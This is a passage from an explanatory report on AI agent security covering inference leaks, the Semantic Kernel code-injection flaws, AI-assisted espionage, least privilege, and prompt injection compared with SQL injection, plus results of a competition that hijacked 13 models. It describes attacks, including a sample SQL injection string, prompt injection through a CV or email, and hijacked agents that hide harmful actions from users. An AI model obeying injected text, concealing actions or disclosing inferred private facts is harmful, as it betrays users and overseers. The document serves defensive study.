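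### Secrets that nobody wrote down

Even perfect permissions would not prevent the exposure in Anthropic's example, where an agent deduced salaries from documents it was allowed to read. Suppose Ben is allowed to see his team's budget and staff list. The budget puts total annual salaries at £412,000 before a colleague left and £346,000 afterwards. If nothing else changed, the colleague earned £66,000. Ben could do the subtraction himself if he thought of it, but an assistant might include the result in an answer about the budget even if he hadn't.

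Database specialists call this the inference problem and have long known that permissions on individual records don't solve it. An agent may also draw the inference and state it without being asked.

*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. In one example, an appointment date appears in one conversation and a booking code in another, and according to a later directory entry, the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. No single conversation reveals that the user is in counselling, but together they do. The researchers built 288 cases like this and gave an assistant an ordinary task that did not require the sensitive fact.

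Across six memory systems, the assistant repeatedly stated the complete fact in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, even though it was instructed not to volunteer private details. The figures come from one small open model, Qwen3.5-9B. A stronger model might disclose less, but it might also connect the clues better. Screening each conversation before storing it would not reliably help, because the entry that makes the others sensitive may come later.

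### What the law counts as a breach

Several legal definitions of a breach don't require an intruder. The definition in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers accidental breaches of security that lead to unauthorised disclosure of personal data. Britain's regulator uses nearly the same definition and counts sending personal data to the wrong recipient as a breach. If the assistant tells Ben about the medical leave, that would probably qualify.

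American definitions vary more. The federal health privacy rules under HIPAA cover impermissible uses and disclosures of patient information, but exempt some inadvertent disclosures between authorised staff of the same organisation. California's notification law applies only to the unauthorised acquisition of listed types of data, which include Social Security numbers and medical information but not a salary on its own.

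It is less clear how these laws would treat the £66,000. Ben had permission to read both documents, so a European regulator might ask whether the company had used personal data for an improper purpose rather than whether it had suffered a breach. Fu and colleagues give the example of an agent that reveals a company's walk-away price to the other side in a negotiation. None of these laws would cover that, because they all protect personal data.

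Treating data abuse as a data breach is therefore often correct when determining legal duties. It is less useful for prevention, because incidents that trigger the same duty to notify can have causes that need different controls.

### Disclosure without an intruder, by the three questions

When the assistant tells Ben about the medical leave because it searched with wider permissions than his, the risk reduces fully to conventional security. The cause is excessive access, and the file server can enforce the fix whatever the model does. Responders can find the read in the logs and correct the permission.

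Ana's message to Ben's team is different. Security teams are used to this kind of leak coming mainly from human carelessness, and their usual controls are staff training and filters that recognise things like card numbers. A filter cannot easily detect that a sentence about medical leave is fine for Ana but not for Ben. Information-flow control could stop the message if the personnel file had a label restricting its readers, but the company would have to be able to state that restriction beforehand. Afterwards, responders can follow the normal procedure for notifying the people affected, but they will find permitted reads and an ordinary message in the logs, with no account to close and perhaps no faulty code to patch. Better instructions for the agent would make a repeat less likely but would not rule it out.

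For the deduced salary, the cause has an established name. The available control is to prevent the subtraction by taking away Ben's access to either document, but he needs both for his work.

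## Is misusing an agent the same as misusing an API?

Suppose a hotel-booking site has an API that lets other programs search rooms and manage reservations. People could misuse it in three main ways. A customer might change the reservation number in a request and receive a stranger's booking, which they aren't authorized to see. A competitor might copy every price by sending a million searches, each of them permitted. An attacker might put code in the city field, hoping the site will paste it into a command and run it. Engineers call this an unsafe parameter.

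Each kind has an established control. On every call, the server can check whether the caller owns the reservation, limit how many calls the caller makes per minute, and accept only values of the expected form. Infosecurity Magazine recommends similar controls for agents, arguing that an agent in production is an API client and that the main risk is what it has permission to do.

Some agent failures are the same as API misuse. An agent that retries a failed booking thousands of times burdens the server just as a badly written script would, and the same rate limit stops both. Microsoft found two vulnerabilities in its own software that involved both calls beyond a caller's rights and unsafe parameters.

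### The Semantic Kernel vulnerabilities

Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents, supplies much of an agent's scaffolding. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) explained how its researchers had used a single prompt to run a program of their choice on the computer that hosted an agent.

For the first vulnerability, CVE-2026-26030, they built an agent that finds hotels. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls a search tool with "Paris" as the city. The framework then did the following:

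1. It inserted the city into a line of Python code that kept only the records whose city was "Paris".
2. It ran that line with `eval`, a function that executes text as code.
3. If the supposed city contained a closing quotation mark and then more code, Python ran the extra code as well.

The framework's developers had foreseen this and added a blocklist that rejected any line containing certain dangerous names. The researchers bypassed it with names that were not on the list, and opened the Windows calculator as a harmless demonstration. The repaired version relies mainly on allowlists, which accept a few safe constructs, such as comparisons and arithmetic, and reject everything else. MITRE's official record, *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), classifies the flaw as code injection, a category much older than agents,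 and gives it the maximum severity score of 10.

The second vulnerability, CVE-2026-25592, involved a tool that runs Python in a cloud container, isolated from the agent's own machine. A helper function copies files from the container to that machine. Somebody had accidentally marked this function as a tool, so the model could call it and choose where each file went. An injected prompt could therefore make the agent write a malicious script inside the container and copy it to the Windows Startup folder, where it would run the next time the user signed in. Microsoft removed the marking and added a check on file locations for developers who call the function from their own code.

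Both vulnerabilities pass all three questions. The causes are familiar, and Microsoft compares them to early web applications that passed visitors' input straight into database queries. The fixes work regardless of what the model does, because no input can make it call a function it no longer has. The advice on incidents would apply to any compromised server. It is to install the update, determine how long the vulnerable version was running, look for programs that the agent's process had no reason to start, and replace any credentials that process could reach.

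The fixes don't prevent the prompt injection that began both attacks, so an attacker who hijacks the repaired hotel finder can still make it search for the wrong city. But the attacker can no longer use the search to take control of the computer, which was the reason for the score of 10. Other frameworks are likely to contain similar bugs. In June, Microsoft (2026) described a chain of flaws in AutoGen Studio, an interface for prototyping agents, that untrusted web content could exploit. Microsoft advises developers to treat every parameter the model can influence as if an attacker had written it. Web developers have long had the same rule for anything a visitor types.

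### Attackers who use agents

People can also misuse an agent by using it to attack somebody else's systems. The best-known case is an espionage campaign from September 2025, which Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

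Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to a break-in. The tools were mostly ordinary open-source programs for security testing, such as network scanners and password crackers. The agent sometimes reported stolen credentials that did not work.

This way of working has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, finds it in every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals.

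In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers used agent frameworks designed for authorised security testing. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The frameworks made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. The NCSC said good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

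The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reached the same conclusion a week later, after responding to many incidents in federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) states that the frameworks don't change attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. It recommends measures that security teams already know, including fast patching, phishing-resistant logins, least privilege and network segmentation.

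This is strong evidence that agent risks can reduce to conventional ones, because the two agencies described real incidents across many sectors and neither has a product to sell. For the organisations under attack, the answer to all three questions was yes in nearly every case. But many of those organisations may not have had any agents, so the finding doesn't show how well they could protect one.

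Speed can make conventional controls less effective. Anthropic describes an intruder who went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud environment in about three hours. Revoking the token would have been the right response, but doing so the next morning would have been too late. Anthropic also describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware, and rebuilt it until they no longer did. Attackers have always modified their tools to avoid detection, but this used to take time and skilled labour.

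The NCSC's November finding predates some relevant evidence. On 1 December, the agency announced "a significant step up in cyber capability". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest practice network built by Britain's AI Security Institute, and that the network contained no deliberately planted flaw. The agency still gave the conventional advice to expose less to the internet and patch within hours. If agents start to find many flaws that software makers don't know about, patching will come too late for the first victims, although reducing exposure will still help them.

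### What a model provider can tell from a request

The model's provider has a harder problem than the victims. The spies could send Claude the same kinds of request as other customers, so they did not need to break into Anthropic's systems. They divided the operation into small technical tasks, each of which "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", and claimed to work for security firms testing defences.

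A network's owner and a spy can send identical requests to scan the network for weak points. Such a request is within the customer's permissions, can stay under any rate limit, and contains no unsafe parameter. The provider needs to know whether the owner agreed to the scan, but cannot learn that from the request.

Anthropic detected the campaign because the activity was so sustained, peaking at several operations per second. Other attackers may be less conspicuous. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The espionage group received the highest possible risk score, but it had used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. The group stood out because it had linked the techniques together so that the agent could carry out most of an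 attack without help.

All 13,873 actions in that study fitted existing categories in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. This agrees with the NCSC's finding but supports it less than it seems to, because the researchers had selected accounts detailed enough to match to the catalogue. The catalogue also had no category for an agent that plans and links the steps itself.

Anthropic now blocks some requests outright on its most capable models, such as those for developing ransomware. For riskier work that both attackers and defenders do, it has a programme that verifies defenders. The company can establish a customer's identity more easily than their intent, but identity isn't always a reliable guide to intent. One extortionist claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies he had broken into. In another case,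 an attacker worked for about three weeks with a stolen key to a victim's AI account, so the provider would have seen a legitimate customer. The NCSC also found attackers using open models and illegal resellers of API access, which puts them partly or wholly outside a provider's checks.

Sellers of security-testing tools have long had a similar dilemma. But a seller usually doesn't see how customers use a scanner, whereas a provider processes every request and has a chance to refuse it. By the three questions, this side of the problem reduces only partly to conventional security, because the provider's API has no flaw to repair and its controls rest on uncertain judgements about intent. Anthropic's response, however, was fairly conventional. It banned the accounts, notified the victims and worked with the authorities.

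### Least privilege for one GitLab issue

Organisations that run their own agents know more about what their users want, but they still have to translate it into permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues show how hard this is with the GitLab task mentioned earlier. A user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done, and then asks it to summarise the same issue. The agent works in the user's own logged-in browser, so without further limits it can do anything the user can. The least permissions would change at each step:

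| What happens | What the agent needs | What it should not have |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a comment | Access to issue 745 and its comment box | Anything else in GitLab or the browser session |
| The user asks for a summary | Read access to issue 745 | The comment box, which it no longer needs |
| The agent finds that issue 745 depends on another issue | Read access to that issue as well | The comment box, and all unrelated issues |

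Nobody could have written this policy before the first request, because nobody knew yet that the task would concern issue 745 or involve a comment. Whoever sets up the agent has to allow everything a likely request might need, which could mean reading and commenting on every issue the user can open. The result is a normal permission list that is far broader than any row of the table.

The case in the last row would be difficult even if someone wrote a new policy after each request. The user asked only about issue 745, but a good summary may have to cover the issue that 745 depends on, which the agent discovers only by reading the page. Anyone who can comment on issue 745 could add a link for the agent to follow. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, whether following the link is helpful or harmful depends on who supplied the text that changed the task and how far the task changed. Current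 agents cannot reliably tell where an instruction came from, and there is no fixed rule for how large a change is too large.

Taking permissions away is awkward too. The agent could clear its context window before the summary and start again with a new policy. This is secure, but the agent loses what it learned from the earlier work. If it keeps the context, text from strangers is still there when the next policy takes effect, and could influence that policy if a model helps write it. Researchers are trying to generate and verify such policies automatically.

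It also matters where the policy is enforced. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks can't easily distinguish posting a comment from deleting one. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox that checks the resulting web requests, because these show much more clearly what the agent is doing.

Companies don't write policies like this for employees. A new engineer typically gets access to a whole project and keeps it between tasks. This works tolerably well because an engineer who finds a stranger's comment asking for private files will normally ignore or report it. An agent may do what the comment asks, so broad permissions that are reasonable for the engineer can be dangerous for an agent doing the same job.

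### Permitted calls that are harmful together

Suppose the agent has the broad permission list, so it can read and comment on every issue its user can open. Issue 745 is public, but it depends on a private issue that describes an unfixed security flaw. The agent reads the private issue and posts a helpful summary of both as a comment on issue 745. The permission list allows each call, but together they publish the flaw. If the agent had commented before reading the private issue, the same two permissions would have caused no harm.

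The second Semantic Kernel attack also combined two available tools. One wrote a script to a harmless location, and the other moved it to where it could do damage. Microsoft could fix this easily because one of the tools should never have been available, whereas the agent in the GitLab case needs both permissions for its ordinary work.

Conventional security has some rules about combinations of actions. A rate limit, for example, blocks the thousandth call even though it allowed the first. Another is separation of duties, under which an employee who can change a supplier's bank details can't also approve payments to that supplier. A company can apply the same rule to its agents by giving these two powers to different agents or requiring a person to approve the payment. Information-flow control would prevent the GitLab leak without a list of forbidden sequences, because it would block the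 public posting of anything derived from the private issue, however many calls came in between.

These rules work if somebody can say beforehand which combinations are harmful. An agent with 20 tools can make 400 sequences of two calls, 8,000 of three and 160,000 of four, before counting variations in their parameters. Nobody can review them all, and many are harmful only in certain circumstances. For example, once the flaw has a fix, the user may want the agent to publish the same summary that would have been a leak a week earlier.

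Human approval is a weak safeguard if the reviewer sees only one call at a time. Infosecurity Magazine makes this point about reviewers who can't see the whole chain of actions, and says the next breach may look like "a normal API request from a valid identity". A reviewer who saw only the proposed comment on issue 745 might not realise that part of it came from a private page.

Harmful sequences of calls therefore reduce only partly to API misuse. Excessive permission is a familiar cause, but here the permission is excessive only for a particular request, which nobody had made when the administrator granted it. Established controls reliably enforce the rules an organisation has stated, but they give no protection against sequences it did not think of. After the GitLab leak, responders could find both calls in the logs and delete the comment, but neither call broke a rule, and removing either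 permission would stop the agent from doing work its users need.

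## Is prompt injection an old kind of injection attack?

The GitLab agent might also publish the private issue because a stranger left a comment telling it to. Conventional controls can limit the damage, but they don't stop the agent from treating the stranger's comment as an instruction. The term prompt injection dates from 2022 and recalls an older attack, SQL injection, which developers know how to prevent. One public vulnerability database already lists EchoLeak under injection. If prompt injection has the same mechanism as SQL injection, developers should be able to prevent it in the same way.

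### SQL injection and its cure

SQL is the language in which programs query most databases. Suppose the hotel-booking site lets its staff look up bookings by surname, and a careless developer builds the query by pasting whatever they type into a line of SQL:

```
"SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'"
```

If someone types Smith, the database looks for bookings under 'Smith'. The quotation marks show the database where the name begins and ends, but a user can type quotation marks too. The surname O'Brien contains one, so the database takes the name to be O and reports an error in what follows. An attacker can do the same thing on purpose by typing `x' OR 'a'='a`, which produces this query:

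```
SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE surname = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
```

Since 'a' always equals 'a', the condition is true for every booking, and the database returns them all.

The cure is a parameterised query, also known as a prepared statement. The developer writes the query with a placeholder where the surname will go:

```
SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE surname = ?
```

The program sends the surname separately. The database works out the structure of the query from this line alone, and then can only compare the surname with the entries in the column. Staff can now find O'Brien, and the attacker's text matches only a guest whose surname is exactly that text.

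This works for every possible surname, however cleverly written, because the database doesn't have to recognise an attack. A placeholder can hold only a value, so the developer needs an allowlist for other inputs, such as the name of the column to sort by. If the developer misses a query, the database is still vulnerable, but they can find that query by reading the code and fix it permanently.

### Why a context window has no placeholder

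In December 2025, Britain's NCSC published a warning against the comparison with SQL injection. Its technical director for platforms research, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, wrote that many security professionals with web experience make this comparison, and called it dangerous. (The agency doesn't disclose most surnames.)

His example is a recruitment system that uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so. A web developer would look for a placeholder to put the CV in. Many model providers seem to offer one, because their interfaces accept the developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of tools in separate fields.

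But the provider's software joins these fields into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, with markers between them. The model predicts the next token from the whole sequence, with no earlier step that settles which parts are instructions, whereas the database settles this by reading the query before the surname. Even if outsiders can't forge the markers, the markers only influence what the model produces. Training can make the model unlikely to obey a sentence inside the CV, but nothing makes that impossible.

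Researchers are trying to detect injected instructions, train models to rank the developer's instructions above anything in the data, and mark the data more clearly. David C thinks these methods are worth using, but observes that they all impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two".

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the separation of instructions from data as an open research problem, and cites parameterised queries and the no-execute bit as precedents. Nobody has settled on a precise definition of this separation for language models, or shown that a useful model could provably follow one with reasonable overhead. The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past a separation that depends on the model. It doesn't prove this, but points out that attackers have repeatedly defeated similar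 defences in image-recognition models and, so far, in language models.

Even perfectly separating instructions from data would leave a problem that SQL doesn't have. A surname in a SQL query only determines which rows match, whereas a CV is supposed to influence the model's judgement. An agent that ignored every instruction in its data could still copy a false account number from an invoice into a payment.

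The comparison with SQL can also lead developers to the wrong defence. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Microsoft had a similar problem with the blocklist in Semantic Kernel, and solved it with an allowlist of safe constructs. The allowlist worked because Python has a fixed grammar and a hotel search needs very little of it. A developer can also require a date field to contain a date, but no allowlist could cover everything that people legitimately write in emails.

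SQL injection does offer one lesson, about timing. According to David C, the attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL was a core part of many websites and few had dealt with the risk. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* names Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of that period. The flaw became rare only after a decade of breaches, even though it had a complete fix. David C fears a similar wave of attacks as companies add generative AI to most of their applications, and prompt injection may have no complete fix.

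### An inherently confusable deputy

David C suggests treating prompt injection as a confused-deputy problem instead. In the textbook example, many users share a machine that has a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler has permission to write to the folder that holds the billing records. A user without that permission tells the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrites the records.

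The compiler wrongly uses its own authority for a file that the user chose. If it uses the user's authority instead, the operating system refuses the request. Similarly, a delegation token lets the company assistant use Ben's authority when it answers his question about his project.

Both fixes depend on knowing who made the request. The compiler gets the file name from an identifiable user, and Ben's question arrives through Ben's session. But a hijacked email assistant makes its tool call after reading Ana's request and a stranger's email together. Nothing in the call reliably shows which of the two led to it, so no other program can determine whether to apply Ana's permissions or the stranger's.

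For this reason, David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can repair a classical confused deputy, but he argues that with a model they can only make an attack less likely or less harmful. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use of a language model.

His prediction is more cautious than the phrase suggests. He writes that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. His argument rests on how current models work, so it doesn't rule out a future design that keeps instructions and data apart. OpenAI was not much more hopeful that month, although it has a commercial reason for optimism. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports that the company said such attacks on its browser agent were unlikely to disappear soon.

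The comparison with a confused deputy gives developers better guidance than the comparison with SQL. They should estimate the possible damage by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. David C also recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This rule came out of an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

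Under this rule, an assistant that had read a stranger's email could do only what the stranger could do. It could summarise the email for Ana, but it couldn't search her mailbox for related messages, which is the sort of help she wants. The Record reports that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Other designs restrict the agent less, but all of them assume that an attacker may sometimes control the model's requests.

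### Instructions that an agent has to follow

An agent designed to avoid the problem by ignoring every instruction except the user's would fail at many ordinary tasks. It couldn't learn to use an unfamiliar tool, because a tool's documentation consists of instructions that somebody else wrote. It also couldn't install a program for a user who expects it to follow the steps on the program's web page.

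Christodorescu and colleagues therefore compare prompt injection with dynamic code loading, in which a running program fetches and runs more code. Agents do something similar when they read tool descriptions through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, or use add-ons such as Anthropic's Claude Skills. In both cases, the program needs outside material to do its job, and some of that material may be hostile.

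Web browsers face this problem on almost every page. A news site may run scripts from an advertiser, a video service and a company that counts visitors. Browsers have several protections against a bad script, and agents have only partial counterparts:

| Browser protection | What it does | Nearest counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Content Security Policy | Lets the site's owner list where the page may load scripts from | A list of permitted tools and sites, although a permitted site can still carry a stranger's text |
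| Same-Origin Policy | Keeps a page from one site from reading another site's data | None within the context window, where any text can affect any later action |
| Sandboxed frame | Confines outside content to part of the page, with few powers | Training the model to rank its sources, which usually works |
| Subresource Integrity | Rejects a script that has changed since the developer approved it | A similar check on approved tool documentation, but not on a new email |

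The browser can apply these rules because it has reliable provenance, a record of where each script came from. It fetches a script from a particular address, usually over a connection that verifies the server. An agent's scaffolding can record that a page came from GitLab, but this doesn't show who wrote each part of the page, which mixes the project owner's words with comments from strangers.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that an agent might have more freedom to use documentation that its publisher has signed. A signature would help by establishing who published the text, but the publisher may still be careless or malicious.

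The browser also runs scripts in a sandbox, which restricts every script in the same way whatever it contains. An instruction in an email is not isolated like this, so if the model follows it, the model can use any tool available to the agent to carry it out.

A third difference is that a website's owner chooses the scripts when building the page, so somebody can write the rules in advance. Agent users often give an incomplete request and rely on the agent to find the remaining instructions while it works. Conventional systems can also enforce control-flow integrity, a policy on which instructions a program may run next. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* finds no equivalent for agents.

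Of the three comparisons, code loading fits best, because it explains why agents can't just reject outside instructions and what would make those instructions safer to accept. But it offers security teams little reassurance, since Christodorescu and colleagues describe dynamic code loading as still very challenging, even in systems with both provenance and a sandbox.

### A competition to hijack 13 models

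Agents currently depend partly on the model to resist prompt injection, so it matters how often the model fails. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a large public competition in late 2025 that tested this. The competition's sponsors included Britain's AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results.

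Participants tried to hijack agents in 41 scenarios. In 18 of these, the agent used tools for tasks such as shopping or healthcare; in 15, it worked on code; and in 8, it operated a computer through the screen. Each scenario had an innocent task, a place where an outsider could plausibly put text, and a harmful action that the participant tried to make the agent take. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and the attacker tries to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and didn't reveal it in its final answer.

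The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises that participants hijacked all 13 models at least once, but also that the models differed sharply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, which participants hijacked in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they hijacked in every one.

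These rates are lower than the rates of harmful action because a successful attack also had to stay hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer met the other criteria in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5%. The most resistant models took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts.

In other respects, the competition was easier than a real attack. Participants could see the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They didn't test longer attacks, in which the attacker can respond to what the agent does. Several of the researchers work for companies whose models took part, but the competition hid the models' names from participants, so they couldn't favor a particular company's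 model.

More capable models weren't reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a difficult science test, but attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. Across all the models, the correlation between science scores and resistance was weak and not statistically significant. Dziemian and colleagues attribute more of the difference to the model family and how its developer trained it. An organisation can therefore reduce its risk considerably by choosing a resistant model, but it can't assume that a more capable model will be more resistant.

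The researchers also collected 2,679 successful attacks and retried them on every model. The 44 that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the others. None of those that had worked against the open model Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who defeats the most resistant model may therefore have a text that also works against many other agents.

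### How resistant are the models of late 2026?

All 13 models now have successors. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, lists five more rounds of the competition up to August 2026. Developers use attacks from some of these rounds in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the failure rate of defences against indirect prompt injection fell from 3.77% to 0.21% in the company's own tests. On 1,810 attacks from the Gray Swan competitions, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro isn't comparable, because it is the success rate of single attempts, most of which had never succeeded against any target.

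Astra does even better, with a success rate of 99.99%, when the hostile instruction comes directly from a user trying to override the developer. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same difference for the previous generation, which resisted direct attacks well but did worse when attacks came through tools and outside content. This is a weakness for agents because their work is largely reading such content.

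*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card for those two models, reports that Anthropic's models have improved too. It also describes a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1, "accepting unverifiable claims of authorization". A model with that weakness may do what an outsider wants because it cannot check whether a supposed permission is genuine. This is the same lack of provenance that separates agents from browsers.

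It is hard to tell from these results how safe a system is, because a fixed set of attacks can make a defence look much stronger than it is. A developer can improve a filter until it stops every attack in the set, but a real attacker will then look for one outside it. Researchers call an attack adaptive if it is designed with the defence in mind. Dziemian and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which adaptive attacks easily bypassed defences for which earlier tests had reported a 0% attack success rate. NIST saw the same effect in January 2025, when new attacks raised the success rate against a then-current agent from 11% to 81%.

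Using a second model to screen the first one's inputs or actions doesn't remove the difficulty. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that attackers can prepare separately for the model and its guard, then defeat both at once. A parameterised query avoids this problem because its protection doesn't depend on judging whether an input is hostile.

Another of OpenAI's tests shows how much a result depends on who designs the attack. The company gave agents a browsing task in which they would find a simulated message board with instructions to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. It repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time, although it had resisted most attacks elsewhere. Astra looked at the board but never followed the instructions.

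Astra's improvement seems real because it appears in several different tests, but none shows how the model would fare against a determined attacker who had studied it. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker and used attacks from the same system in its internal tests. The competition attacks date from April 2026 or earlier, before anyone outside OpenAI could have designed them for Astra. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from finding them, but one real success is enough to show that a model isn't immune.

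### What a 1% failure rate means over many attempts

An attacker who can keep trying will probably get past even a guard that is right 99% of the time. In general, if attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to a guard that fails 1% of the time, and to the failure rates in OpenAI's internal test before and after the improvement:

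| Success rate per attempt | After 15 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.77% | 44% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 14% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.21% | 3% | 19% | 65% |

The improvement from 3.77% to 0.21% matters a great deal against an attacker with 15 attempts, but less against one with 500. The guard still lets some attacks through, whereas a parameterised query would have zero in every cell of the row.

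The 63% figure assumes that the result of one attempt doesn't change the odds of the next. Real attacks break this assumption, and their true odds can be higher or lower. An attacker who sends the same failed text 100 times will probably do much worse than 63%. Some tasks may also be far safer than others. Suppose the agent fails 10% of the time on one task in ten and never on the rest, which averages to 1%. An attacker who picks a task at random and tries it 100 times then has only about a 10% chance of success, which is roughly the chance of picking a vulnerable task.

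Attackers can keep finding new attacks and can often reuse the ones that work. In the competition, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants weren't running out of ideas. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again. An attacker whose attempts succeed only 0.5% of the time may therefore, after a long search, have a text that works at least half the time.

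A rate limit slows an attacker's repeated attempts. If an agent accepts ten messages a day from one sender, 100 attempts take ten days instead of a few minutes. But an attacker can use many senders or write to many organisations. An attacker who sends just one hostile email to each of 500 companies, with a 1% chance of success at each, would hijack five agents on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

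Detection can help much more if it ends the attack. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failure has a 10% chance of alerting somebody who then blocks the attacker for good. The attacker's overall chance of success is:

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 9%

That figure holds however many attempts the attacker is willing to make. If a failure raises the alarm only 1% of the time, the chance rises to about 50%. David C likewise recommends recording failed tool calls and API calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack and may leave traces of early versions.

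The calculation assumes that the attacker practises on the victim's own agent. Someone who wants to hijack a widely sold assistant can buy a copy and practise on it without the victim noticing. Detection therefore protects an unusual, private agent better than a popular product. The calculation also assumes that the block lasts, but an attacker can return with a new email address.

### Is phishing a closer match?

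Phishing is a familiar risk that security teams can reduce but not remove. An attacker sends a deceptive message that persuades an employee to do something harmful, such as approving a payment. Like an agent, the employee has real permissions and has to read messages from strangers. Companies respond with training, limited permissions, second approvals and a way to report suspicious messages. A team that thinks of prompt injection as phishing will at least not expect a patch to end it. Dziemian and colleagues note that some of the more successful strategies in the competition resembled social engineering, the wider practice of manipulating people.

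However, agents differ from employees in two ways that matter for defence. A message that fools one accountant may not fool the next, but all copies of a model share the same weaknesses, and different models share some of them. In the competition, one family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. An employee who has second thoughts can also warn the security team, whereas a hijacked agent may give its user an ordinary-looking answer. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did this.

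The answer to the first of the three questions, about the cause, is partly yes for prompt injection. Conventional security has long had names for mixing instructions with data and for a deputy program that uses its authority for the wrong person. But in older software, these problems come from a mistake in a particular program, which a developer can find and correct. The hijacked email assistant may contain no such mistake, because it works by reading Ana's request and a stranger's email together.

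Prompt injection differs from older injection attacks in how well it can be controlled. No existing security control stops a model from following injected text as reliably as a parameterised query stops SQL injection. Even a defence with a 99.79% success rate lacks the guarantee that it will hold for every input. Conventional controls can still restrict what the agent does after it follows injected text.

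Incident response is partly conventional. David C suggests that organisations may need to log the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. With these logs, responders may be able to find the hostile email, see which actions followed and undo some of them. They can block the sender and that text, but they can't fix the assistant so that a differently worded email will fail. Only further training can make the model less likely to follow such an email's instructions, and most organisations have to wait for their provider to do it.

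## Can false data, stored memory or a tampered model corrupt an agent?

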